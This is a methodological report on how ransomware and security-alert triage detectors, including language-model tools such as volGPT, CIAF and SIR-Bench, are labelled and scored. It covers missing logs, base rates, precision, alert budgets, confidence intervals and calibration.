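A labeller can only use the evidence that the attacker and the storage settings have left. Sophos (2023) found logs missing in nearly 42% of the intrusions it studied from January 2022 to mid-2023. Attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those cases, or about a third of all the intrusions studied.

Neglect played a larger part in the more recent cases in *Nowhere, man*. The most common reason for missing logs was that the organisation simply didn't have them, and problems with short storage times doubled in a year. Sophos attributes much of that increase to firewalls that keep their logs for seven days by default, or in some cases for 24 hours. If the wholesaler's firewall had kept logs for only 24 hours, it would have overwritten Monday's scan by late Tuesday, three days before anyone had a reason to look for it.

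Missing records tend to make an attack appear to start later than it did. Without the firewall log, an investigator might date the wholesaler's intrusion from Tuesday's administrator logon. Monday's logon, if a record of it survived elsewhere, would then be labelled harmless in the data set. In 42% of the Sophos cases, investigators could determine only that the attacker had obtained credentials, not how. They confirmed data theft in 50% of the ransomware cases and thought it possible in a further 4%, where they usually lacked firewall logs. An accurate label for that 4% is "unknown", but most test sets have no such value, so somebody has to choose yes or no.

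### Harmless work that looks like encryption

Encrypting a file makes its contents look random, and many detectors look for that. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which for a file is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i, from 0 to 255. A file that repeats one byte has an entropy of zero. If all 256 values are equally common, the entropy is log₂ 256, or 8 bits per byte, the maximum. As *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) explains, well-compressed files also come close to 8, because compression works by removing patterns. Some ransomware makes the overlap worse by encrypting only parts of each file, which saves time and leaves the file's overall entropy lower.

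Detectors that monitor programs' file operations have the same difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues group related operations, such as reading a document, writing an encrypted copy and deleting the original, and then classify each group. Their harmless recordings contained 51,048 groups, of which 956 included the kinds of operation that encryption requires. The system misclassified 272 of these as ransomware, a false-positive rate of 28.4% among the harmless groups that resemble encryption, or 0.53% among all harmless groups. Ahmed and colleagues give both figures, but a reader who sees only the second would badly underestimate the number of false alarms from a machine that compresses archives every night.

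In *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System* (2026), the few false positives came mostly from archiving with tar, synchronising files with rsync and building software. These routine tasks all touch many files in quick succession. A learned model raised false alarms on about 1–2% of the harmless work, and hand-written rules on about 0.5–1%.

Attackers sometimes use legitimate programs as ransomware. Companies use BitLocker, the disk encryption tool included in Windows, to protect data on stolen laptops, and Sophos has seen attackers use it to lock victims out in every year from 2020 to 2025. An administrator and an attacker can leave identical log records when they encrypt a server. The correct label depends on who holds the key and whether the company approved the change, and the log doesn't record either fact.

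### volGPT, an early language-model test

*volGPT* (Kim et al., 2024) was among the first studies to test a language model on ransomware evidence. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The design still shows how labelling decisions affect a score.

The evidence was a set of memory dumps, which are copies of everything in a computer's working memory at one moment. From each dump, an analysis program extracted the list of running processes and, for each one, the process that had started it and some details of its memory. The model received this information with written rules, such as that unusual process names are suspicious and standard Windows names are not. It returned a list of suspicious processes with reasons. On each input, Oh and colleagues ran the model three times and kept the most frequent answer.

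They labelled a process as suspicious if the ransomware had created it in a trial run and it also appeared in the dump. Some ransomware closes and deletes itself after encrypting the files, and they excluded dumps with no ransomware process left. Only 13 dumps remained for the TeslaCrypt family and two for Vipasana, although the data set nominally has 100 per family. The test therefore omitted the situation many responders meet, in which the files are already encrypted and the ransomware is gone.

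The model classified 16,436 processes in total. It flagged 636 of the 655 suspicious ones and 946 harmless ones. Oh and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.1%. By our calculation from their counts, recall was 97% and precision 40%, and a program that labelled every process harmless would have had an accuracy of 96.0%. That comparison is a little harsh, because the tool was meant to shorten the list an investigator reads, and it cut that list from about 39 processes per dump to about four.

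The high recall is harder to defend. The 636 detections came from nine ransomware files, which the test counted repeatedly across dumps. HiddenTear contributed 203 of them, all from one file whose process was called "hidden-tear", and the model's output cited that name as the reason for the detection. The Cerber process was called "cerber". All the families were older than the model's training data, which therefore probably included descriptions of them. The model often missed ordinary Windows programs that the ransomware had used, such as the ones that manage shadow copies, and with TeslaCrypt it found only 18 of 32 suspicious processes.

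The model's false alarms also had mundane causes. Windows stores only the first 14 characters of a process name in the field the tool reads, and the model mistook cut-off names like "searchindexer." for attempts at disguise. It sometimes flagged a standard Windows process it had been told to trust, and then flagged everything that process had started. Oh and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on names and the lack of dumps from uninfected computers. Without those dumps, the test could not measure how often the model would find ransomware where there was none.

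### Thirty minutes on one Azure machine

A later test, reported by Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia (2025) in *Cloud Investigation Automation Framework (CIAF)*, has more impressive headline figures, with precision, recall and F1 scores of about 93% in detecting ransomware from cloud logs. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The framework stores expert knowledge about each type of attack, including which data to fetch and what to tell the language model, and the model then gives the verdict. The experiment, which the paper calls a proof of concept, is small enough to follow from start to finish.

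Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia set up one Windows virtual machine in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They had Azure collect Windows events and performance counters, which are regular measurements of things like processor load and free memory. They then ran a script that encrypted files, as a malicious insider might, and noted the time by hand. The analysis covers 30 minutes and the results have 30 rows, which fits one row a minute. Six rows are labelled "ransomware" and 24 are labelled "normal".

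The model received only performance data, not the Windows events, so it had no evidence of logons, file names or deleted shadow copies. From 39 counters, the researchers selected the four that varied most during the half hour, as measured by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). All four measure memory: the memory that processes occupy, the part they don't share, the memory that Windows has committed to programs, and the memory still available.

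Selecting counters by standard deviation favours some for reasons unrelated to ransomware, because a standard deviation has the same unit as the counter. A counter in bytes can vary by hundreds of millions, while a percentage can't vary by more than 100, so byte counters rank higher unless someone first puts the counters on a common scale. The paper describes no such step. Disk reads and writes per second, which bear more directly on file encryption, were among the counters dropped. The selection also used the attack minutes themselves, so the choice of counters for the test depended partly on the test data.

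Next, the researchers replaced the numbers with words such as "Low", "Normal" and "High", according to how many standard deviations each value lay from the average. They took both the average and the standard deviation from the same half hour. Suppose, for simplicity, that a counter stays at one level in normal minutes and rises by an amount d during the attack, which takes up a share p of the window. The average is then pd above the normal level and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)), so the attack minutes lie

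(1 − p)d / (d√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

standard deviations above the average. The size of the rise, d, has cancelled out. With six attack minutes in 30, p is 0.2 and the result is 2, whether memory use rose by ten megabytes or ten gigabytes. If the attack had filled 24 of the 30 minutes, the result would be 0.5, and the attack would have looked normal. (This is an own calculation; real counters also fluctuate.) The words therefore partly reflect where the researchers placed the window, which they could do only because they knew when the attack had happened.

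Finally, the researchers told the model in its instructions that in ransomware the three measures of memory use should be at least "High" and that "AvailableBytes should be at least Low". To classify each row as normal or ransomware, the model only had to check four words against this description. The description is also ambiguous, since "at least Low" would normally include "Normal" and "High", whereas the researchers presumably meant low or lower. The framework starts only after a user has selected the attack to look for, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can discover that something is wrong.

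### What the 93% consists of

The published results give these counts:

| | Model answers "ransomware" | Model answers "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ransomware minute** | 4 | 2 |
| **Normal minute** | 0 | 24 |

The model labelled 28 of 30 rows correctly, an accuracy of 93%. It was right on four of the six ransomware rows, a recall of 67%, and on all 24 rows for normal minutes, a recall of 100%. The headline recall of 93% is the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of rows in each class. This average always equals the accuracy, because multiplying each class's recall by its number of rows gives the number of correct answers in that class. Readers who take "recall" in its usual sense will think the model detected 93% of the ransomware rows.

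We calculated the remaining figures in this part. A program that always answered "normal" would be right on 24 of 30 rows, giving it 80% accuracy and 80% weighted recall. The model was right on four more rows than this program would be.

Six rows are also too few to establish a recall. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 30% to 90%. That interval treats the six minutes as independent trials, although they come from one run of one script on one machine. Counted by attack, the model detected one out of one, and the interval runs from 21% to 100%.

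The test produced no false positives, but 24 normal minutes are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. If each normal minute had a 12% chance of a false alarm, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 24, so the data can't rule out rates up to about 12%. The true rate may be far lower, but at 12%, a system that judges one row a minute, or 1,440 a day, would raise about 170 false alarms a day from a single machine.

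The results also don't show which two ransomware minutes the model missed. If they were the first two, the script had two minutes to encrypt files before the alarm went off, whereas missing the last two would have made no difference because the alarm had already gone off.

### Four comparisons that the experiment lacks

Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia claim a significant improvement in detection but compare the framework with no other method. The simplest comparison would be a fixed rule with the same thresholds, which answers "ransomware" if available memory is low and the other three measures are high. If the rule scored 28 of 30 or better, the language model would have added only cost and variability. The rule might score worse, for instance if the model sensibly answered "ransomware" when one measure just missed its threshold, and that would be evidence that the model helps. The paper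 doesn't name the model it used, so nobody can exactly repeat the language model's side of this comparison.

To test whether the word scale works outside the half hour that produced it, the researchers could fix the average and standard deviation during ordinary work, then attack a second machine with a different amount of memory. *SHIELD* (2025), a detector that monitors disk activity from outside the computer, provides an example of repeated trials. Its developers ran ten ransomware programs and ten harmless ones for six minutes each on each of three disks. Before every run, they restored the machine to a clean state and attached a fresh copy of the disk. This gave them 60 separate runs, compared with one in the Azure experiment.

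The script in Azure was also only one example of ransomware, and another family might use memory differently. A program can read a file in small pieces, encrypt each piece and write it back without needing much memory, so the pattern in the prompt would never appear. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether their system could recognise unfamiliar ransomware, using 49 samples from 24 families that it had not seen in training, and report that it recognised the malicious behaviour in all 49. *On the Generalizability of Machine Learning-based Ransomware Detection in Block Storage* (2024) used an emulator that imitates the disk activity of families such as LockBit, Conti and Black Basta and can encrypt files wholly, partly or at intervals. An emulator is safer and easier to vary than real ransomware, but it covers only behaviour that its makers already know.

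The most serious omission is heavy but harmless work. High memory use with little to spare fits a machine that is encrypting files, but it fits one that is starting a database or exporting a video equally well. The Azure machine's 24 normal minutes apparently included no such work. The block-storage researchers deliberately included bulk file conversion, several kinds of compression, and busy MySQL and PostgreSQL databases. *A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage* (2026) recorded harmless activity that more closely resembles ransomware, using Windows' built-in encryption tool and WinRAR, WinZip and 7-Zip with encryption switched on.

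This would not require a very large experiment. By this report's own calculation, if a detector caught 16 out of 16 separate attacks, the lower end of the Wilson interval for its recall would be at least 80%. To show with 95% confidence that it raises no more than one false alarm a day at one row a minute, it would have to run for about 4,300 harmless minutes, or three days, without a false alarm. Those three days would have to include the backups and the database.

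### A label for each stage

Most of the difficulties with ransomware labels come from asking one word to cover several facts. A better scheme records entry, preparation, the start of encryption and the outcome separately, each with a time, a machine and the evidence for it. For the wholesaler it might look like this:

| Label | What the labeller records | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | First use of the organisation's systems by an attacker, with the account used | Monday 22:14, remote desktop server, accountant's account |
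| **Preparation** | Each step towards the goal, with its own start, end and machines | Scan on Monday; administrator logons on Tuesday; 60 gigabytes sent out on Thursday; Defender switched off before the ransomware ran |
| **Encryption start** | First file encrypted, with the machine that held it and the machine that ran the program | Friday, after 23:40; exact time unknown |
| **Outcome** | For each machine: blocked, failed, partly encrypted or encrypted. For the organisation: data stolen or not | One server blocked; the others encrypted; data stolen |

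Every field must allow "unknown" and, where possible, a range. Windows didn't log when the first file was encrypted at the wholesaler, but the installation record gives the earliest possible time and the ransom note the latest. If two groups were involved, each gets its own entry, with a note of the hand-off. If someone encrypted a machine's files over the network, the scheme can record both the encryption and the absence of a malicious program on that machine.

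A labeller should also name the activity behind each harmless record, such as a backup, an archive job or approved disk encryption, and state who confirmed it. Evaluators can then break down the false positives by cause, and Ahmed and colleagues' two error rates show that they should. The labeller should also record whether the input given to the model contains enough to reach the correct answer. Monday's half hour of logs from the remote desktop server does not, so the way to fix a miss there is to give the model the firewall log as well.

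With these labels, one set of recordings can serve several tests. A tool for stopping ransomware early can be scored on the preparation stage, by the hours left before encryption. A tool for blocking encryption can be scored on the minutes after it starts, and Defender can be credited with the server it protected. The Azure recording would need very little extra work: adding the times of the first and last encrypted files, and the number of files lost by the minute the model first answered "ransomware".

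## From error rates to daily workload

With correct labels, an evaluator can count how often a model is right on a test. But most tests contain a far larger share of attacks than a SOC sees. A model whose "attack" verdicts are mostly right on a test can therefore be wrong nearly every time it gives one in the SOC, even if it is just as good at telling attacks from harmless activity.

The difference comes from the *base rate*, the share of all examined items that are really attacks. Suppose a SOC receives N alerts a day and a share π of them comes from attacks. A model with recall R and false-positive rate F escalates N × π × R attack alerts and N × (1 − π) × F harmless ones. Precision is the attack alerts' share of everything escalated, so N cancels out:

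precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. In the wholesaler's week, π was 2%, R was 80% and F was 4.1%, which gives the same 29% as counting the alerts did. Odds are often easier to use. An "attack" verdict multiplies the odds that an alert is real by R / F. For the wholesaler's model this ratio is about 20, so the verdict turns odds of 2 to 98 into odds of 8 to 20.

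### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this rule to software that looks for intruders. Its example is a site with a couple of dozen users and computers that write a million audit records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, and each leaves ten records, so the base rate is 20 intrusion records per million. Even a detector that recognises every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

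If recall falls from 100% to 70%, precision drops only from 66% to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2%, however good the recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a detector more than missed attacks do. He also expected the person on duty to start ignoring the detector, though there was no direct evidence for this. A longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

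The figure of 1 in 100,000 applies to raw audit records. Language models usually judge alerts that rules have already selected, and attacks are more common among those alerts. As a rule of thumb, half of a high-recall model's "attack" verdicts are right when its false-positive rate is about equal to the base rate of attacks.

The base rate of alerts varies widely. In the two sets of analyst verdicts collected for *Carbon Filter*, it was about 1% and 3%. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% belonged to successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", which correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. If a labeller counts failed attempts as attacks, the base rate at this site rises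 from about 0.01% to more than 27%. The centre has an unusually open research network, so the proportions at other SOCs may be quite different.

### SIR-Bench at other base rates

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services tested their own agent, which investigates alerts in Amazon's cloud. They started with 129 incident patterns from anonymised response records. For each one, they built a cloud environment like the original customer's, carried out the attack steps and kept the resulting CloudTrail logs, which record calls to Amazon's services. A language model then varied the cases by changing names, regions, times and some techniques. Security engineers reviewed the variations and rejected about 15%.

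The result was 794 cases, 475 of them attacks and 319 harmless. The harmless cases include administrative work, deliberately public files and access by business partners, all chosen because they look suspicious. One of five engineers labelled each case and another reviewed it. The two agreed on 94.2% of the attack-or-harmless decisions (kappa 0.87).

The agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks and flagged 85 of the 319 harmless cases, so recall was 97.1% and the false-positive rate 26.6%. Precision in this sample was 461 / (461 + 85), or 84%. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, the same two error rates give

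(0.001 × 0.971) / (0.001 × 0.971 + 0.999 × 0.266) = 0.36%,

or about 0.4%. (These precision figures and those in the table are own calculations.)

| Base rate | Example | Precision | False positives per attack alert found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The SIR-Bench sample | 84% | 0.2 |
| 3% | Customer alerts in *Carbon Filter* | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | Rule writers' alerts in *Carbon Filter* | 3.5% | 27 |
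| 0.1% | Illustration | 0.36% | 274 |
| 0.01% | Supercomputing centre, successful attacks only | 0.04% | about 2,700 |

In a SOC with 100 alerts a day and a base rate of 0.1%, the agent would escalate about 27 harmless alerts a day and one real one about every ten days. Reviewing these is still much less work than examining all 100 alerts, but an analyst would see hundreds of false escalations before each real one.

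This projection assumes that both error rates carry over to everyday alerts, which they may not. The harmless cases in SIR-Bench are deliberately hard, so the agent would probably flag a smaller share of harmless everyday alerts. But for half of the alerts it flags to be real incidents at a base rate of 0.1%, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 26.6% to about 0.1%. A test with 319 harmless cases couldn't show that, because even if the agent had flagged none of them, rates up to 0.9% would have remained plausible. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless cases without a single false positive.

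Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with experienced "Tier 2" analysts, who they say typically detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They attribute these figures to "SOC operational data" and don't describe the sample. The analysts did not work on the SIR-Bench cases, and if the detection figure comes from ordinary SOC records, it omits attacks that nobody discovered. The comparison therefore can't show that the agent is better than people. If the analysts' figures are accurate, their precision would also be only 0.3–0.4% at a base rate of 0.1%, so low precision isn't limited to machines.

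The published results also contain some discrepancies. The rates for the four attack categories imply about 100 false positives, not 85, which would lower precision at the 0.1% base rate to 0.3%. The agent reportedly found at least five pieces of evidence beyond the original alert in 68.4% of attack cases overall, yet no category exceeds 61.2%. The counts are good enough to illustrate the effect of the base rate, but the decimals aren't reliable.

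### Accuracy, closed alerts and F-scores

A program that closes every alert again scores higher on accuracy. If 0.1% of alerts were real incidents, it would be right on 99.9% of alerts. The SIR-Bench agent was right on 88% of its test cases, but would be right on 73% of these alerts.

Chagna and Goldschmidt tested LogBERT, an older and much smaller language model trained to spot unusual logs, on sets of 10,000 samples with different shares of attacks. On the set with 2,000 attacks, its accuracy was 79%, although it found none of them and all 56 samples it flagged as attacks were benign. Oddly, the model found none of the 8,000 attacks in another set but 3,418 of 10,000 in a set that contained only attacks. A model with a fixed threshold should not behave like that on comparable samples, so either the threshold changed or there is an error. The 79% result still shows that a model can have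 fairly high accuracy without detecting any attacks.

The share of closed alerts that were harmless looks reassuring for the same reason. Axelsson noted that intrusions are so rare that the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, whatever the recall. If 1,000 of a million alerts are attack alerts, a program that closes everything would be correct in 99.9% of its closures, and the SIR-Bench agent in about 99.996%. Though these figures differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, the program would miss all 1,000 attack alerts and the agent about 30.

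F1 avoids this problem because it leaves out true negatives, but it can give the same score to models that create very different amounts of work. The wholesaler's model found eight of ten attack alerts and raised 20 false positives in five days. Suppose another model found four of the ten and raised five false positives over the same period. Both would have an F1 of 0.42, but the first would give analysts four false alarms a day and the second would give them one.

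Evaluators who care more about misses can use a recall-weighted version. With TP, FP and FN for true positives, false positives and false negatives, it is

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

At β = 1, the formula gives F1. At β = 3, one miss counts as much as nine false positives, and the wholesaler's model scores higher, 0.68 to 0.40. Whether that ratio is reasonable depends on the consequences of each kind of error. F-scores also depend on the base rate, so scores from tests with different shares of attacks aren't comparable.

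Begimher and colleagues use β = 3 but replace precision with the share of harmless cases that the agent rejects. Their printed formula gives 0.75, not the reported 0.942, apparently because it swaps two terms in the denominator. With the terms in the usual order, the result is 0.94. That score stays at 0.94 for any base rate, while the standard F3 falls from 0.96 in the sample to 0.04 when one alert in a thousand is an attack. Their substitution does have an advantage. An agent that escalated all 794 cases would get zero on their version but 0.94 on the standard one, since so many of the cases are attacks. (Own calculations, except for the reported score.)

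### Curves across all thresholds

All these measures depend on the threshold that separates "attack" from "harmless". If the model gives each alert a score, an evaluator can vary the threshold and plot the results. A *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-positive rate. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall.

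The base rate affects the precision-recall curve but not the ROC curve. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with artificial scores for one attack per 100 harmless items. The ROC curve looks excellent, while the precision-recall curve shows that the detector would be impractical for many security tasks. For instance, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate sits close to the ideal corner of a ROC plot, but at that ratio of attacks to harmless items, only 16% of its alarms are real (own calculation).

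Many researchers have concluded that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better score whenever attacks are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that this doesn't follow. They rewrite both areas as averages over the scores t that the model gives to real attacks:

area under ROC = 1 − average of F(t)

area under precision-recall = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) / A(t)

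Here F(t) is the false-positive rate with the line at t, and A(t) is the share of all items above the line. Dividing by A(t) gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where few items are above the line. If a harmless alert is ranked just above an attack, swapping the two therefore increases the precision-recall area more near the top of the ranking than further down. The ROC area increases by the same amount in both cases.

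Whether to use the area under the precision-recall curve or the ROC curve depends on which errors matter. The precision-recall area suits a team that works down from the highest scores and stops when time runs out. It can mislead a team that is most worried about missing attacks with low scores, even if attacks are extremely rare. But Arp and colleagues are right that a ROC curve alone doesn't show the precision at any particular threshold. Neither area gives the number of alarms an analyst will receive per day.

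### Recall within an alert budget

A SOC can instead start from its *alert budget*, the number of false positives a day that its team has time to examine. To find recall within a budget of B, the evaluator sorts the alerts by score, works down from the highest until the false positives would exceed B a day, and calculates the share of attacks found by then.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses this measure in a simulation of a large company's systems. Fixed attack signatures found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. With a limit of 100 a day, they found 1%. A method that combined several weak signals and gave less weight to common ones found 49% with a limit of ten.

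For the wholesaler, the measure can show which model is better when F1 could not. The model with 20 false positives needs a budget of four false positives a day to reach 80% recall. Raising its threshold can reduce that to one a day. If it still finds six attack alerts, it does better than the other model at that budget too. If it finds only two, a team with little time should choose the other model.

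Other fields that look for rare cases use similar measures. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) describes earlier work on dishonest employees that set an "investigation budget" for the number of alerts shown to an analyst. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) studies transactions of which about one in a thousand is criminal. It reports alerts per 10,000 transactions and recall among the highest-scoring few per cent of transactions.

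A budget calculated from the test labels is somewhat optimistic, because a SOC must set its threshold before it knows which alerts are attacks. When Canale fixed the thresholds on separate simulated data, the main methods kept roughly to the budget of ten false positives a day on average, but exceeded it in two to four of seven test runs. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of tests for industrial control systems, warns that a threshold chosen on the test data may reflect the evaluation's design more than the detector's quality. The money-laundering researchers avoid this by choosing the threshold on an earlier period and reporting recall on a later one.

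### Recall by alert and by attack

The choice between counting alerts and counting attacks matters most when one attack raises far more alerts than the others. In November 2021, an attacker entered a server at the supercomputing centre through a misconfigured database and used it to scan other machines and try passwords. Yang and colleagues' reconstructed timeline includes 1,101 alerts, of which 1,069 are for the same kind of login attempt. Suppose a test combined this attack with ten others that raised ten alerts each. A model that recognised only those login attempts would have a recall of 89% if the test counted alerts, but 9% if it counted attacks (own calculation).

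Counting by case also prevents an evaluator from treating every closed attack alert as a lost attack. Canale counts an attack as lost only if the model closes every alert from that attack.

Recall by attack case rewards indiscriminate escalation. A program that escalated a random 27% of alerts, about the share of harmless cases that the SIR-Bench agent flagged, would have a 95% chance of escalating at least one of ten alerts from the same attack (own calculation). Recall by attack case therefore means little without the number of false positives. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* recommends reporting false alarms per unit of time along with detection delay, but its survey found that researchers rarely do so consistently.

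### Few attacks, many runs

Even a correct measure is uncertain if the test contains few attacks. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). If a model finds ten attacks out of ten, this interval shrinks to the single value 100%, although ten cases can't prove perfect recall. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that such intervals are too narrow. With 100 cases, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. F-scores aren't averages over independent cases, so they need a different method, such as a Bayesian calculation.

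Most organisations suffer too few attacks to measure recall on their own. The supercomputing centre recorded 11 successful attacks in the period covered by the alert data, and four could not be detected from the network alerts. The Wilson interval for the detectable share runs from 35% to 85%. If all 11 had been detectable, the lower end would still be 74% (own calculations).

Near-copies of a case add less information than the same number of independent cases. The 794 cases in SIR-Bench come from only 129 patterns, and an agent that fails on one variation of a pattern may well fail on the others. If all 475 attacks were independent, the interval for the agent's recall would run from 95% to 98%. In the extreme case, where the agent detects either all or none of the attacks from a pattern, the test has at most 129 independent attacks and the interval widens to about 92–99% (own calculation).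 Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also fails in small tests.

Another source of uncertainty is that a language model can change its verdict on identical input, even at "temperature 0", the setting meant to remove randomness. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a model checked 200 add-ons for AI agents for security problems. Its classification changed between runs for 11 of them and with the wording of the instructions for 18. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) repeated searches of logs five times. Most searches gave the same score every time, but about 5% alternated between complete failure and a perfect result. Results were less stable in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), where no model was consistent over three rounds. None of these studies tested alert triage, but their tasks are similar enough to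 it that results from a single run deserve little trust.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, ran each of four models 100 times on two half-hour stretches of the AIT logs, one with an attack and one without. The repeated runs show how stable the verdicts are, but not how well the models detect other attacks, because the test included only one.

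Models with the same average recall can also differ in whether repeated runs help. Suppose two models each have an average recall of 70%. One finds the same 70% of attacks every time, so running it again gains nothing. The other has a 70% chance of finding any given attack on each run. If the SOC runs this second model three times and escalates whenever any run returns "attack", recall rises to 97%, provided the runs are independent. Under the same rule, a false-positive rate of 4% would rise to nearly 12% (own calculation). Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times and report standard deviations of one to three percentage points, but these don't show which of the two patterns applies.

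### Calibration

Many systems attach a confidence to each verdict, and a SOC may let the model close an alert only above a certain level. This works only if the stated confidence agrees with how often the model is actually right, which is called *calibration*. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the verdicts into groups with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

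where nᵢ is the number of verdicts in group i, and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. The error lies entirely in the group that a SOC would be most likely to trust.

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. It is 0.245 in this example. Unlike ECE, it also rewards a model for giving higher probabilities to right verdicts than to wrong ones.

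Models' stated confidence is sometimes far from their actual accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that when models stated at least 80% confidence in code, the code was secure far less often than that. In Canale's simulation, several specially trained triage models stated 90% confidence on every answer, so their confidence could not be used to rank alerts.

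Rare attacks complicate calibration too. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, a model that gives every alert a 0.1% probability of being one is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.001, but it can't distinguish attacks from other alerts. Calibration also doesn't transfer between base rates. Confidence of 84% in an "attack" verdict would be about right in SIR-Bench, but in a SOC with the same error rates and a base rate of 0.1%, it should be 0.4%. Evaluators should therefore check calibration on alerts with the natural proportion of attacks, separately for escalated and closed alerts.

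### The minimum to report

A SOC needs at least the following figures from an evaluation to estimate its own workload and risk. The right-hand column shows how much of this information SIR-Bench provides.

| Figure | Published by Begimher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| True and false positives and negatives, with the unit counted and the source of the labels | Yes, by test case, though the false positives don't match the category results |
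| Base rate in the test, and precision and false positives a day at the base rate expected in use | Only the base rate in the test |
| Recall within a stated alert budget, with the threshold fixed beforehand | No |
| Recall by attack case, with the delay before the first escalation | Recall only |
| 95% intervals that allow for related cases | No |
| Number of runs, and how often the verdict on the same case changed | Ten runs, with averages and standard deviations |
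| Calibration, if stated confidence affects what happens to an alert | No |
| Results of a simple rule and of human analysts on the same cases | No; a range for analysts from other data |

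## How models judge evidence they are given

A model can miss an attack because it never saw the right record. To rule that out, researchers give it the relevant log, alert or file, so any error must come from how it judged the evidence. AuditBench and SIABench both do this, but their results seem to conflict. Some models in AuditBench flagged most of the harmless activity they read, while GPT-5 correctly recognised all 80 false alarms it judged in SIABench.

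### Five models on AuditBench

Anand and colleagues tested five models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Besides triage, the models had to find three kinds of attacker activity in a log: persistence (keeping access, for instance by adding an account), lateral movement (connecting onward to another machine) and exfiltration (sending data out). The models rated each finding as low, medium or high suspicion, and only a "high" rating counted as an attack verdict.

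Each cell below gives recall, then the number of false positives, summed over the laboratory recordings and the scenarios from the OpTC exercise.

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Triage** (10 attacks) | 100%; 15 | 70%; 12 | 100%; 134 | 100%; 133 | 100%; 24 |
| **Persistence** (9) | 56%; 3 | 78%; 8 | 89%; 42 | 78%; 25 | 44%; 18 |
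| **Lateral movement** (24) | 8%; 3 | 21%; 12 | 46%; 45 | 50%; 41 | 21%; 19 |
| **Exfiltration** (7) | 100%; 3 | 71%; 4 | 100%; 37 | 100%; 18 | 43%; 5 |

In triage, the false-positive rate is the share of the 166 log blocks in the harmless scenarios that a model wrongly flagged. It was 9% for GPT-5, 7% for GPT-5 mini, 14% for Llama and about 80% for both Gemini models. In the other three tasks, the rate never exceeds 0.06%, but only because Anand and colleagues divide by the number of log lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 0.06% on lateral movement corresponds to 45 false reports, compared with 11 correct ones.

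The Gemini models' perfect recall in triage is very weak evidence of skill. An attack counts as found if the model flags any one of its blocks, so a program that flagged 80% of blocks at random would have a 79% chance of finding all ten attacks. At GPT-5's flagging rate of 9%, a random program would find only about four, so GPT-5's ten out of ten shows some skill (own calculations).

Even GPT-5 would be impractical as a first filter. Three of its 15 false positives came from 30 minutes of laboratory activity, and the other 12 came from less than seven minutes of OpTC activity. At those rates, it would produce between about 140 and 2,600 false positives a day on a single machine (own calculation). Anand and colleagues didn't intend that use, since an analyst in their scenarios already has an alert and a limited set of log lines to examine. The figure of 2,600 is probably an overestimate, because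 half of the OpTC scenarios had also misled another detector.

### Suspicious names and chains of events

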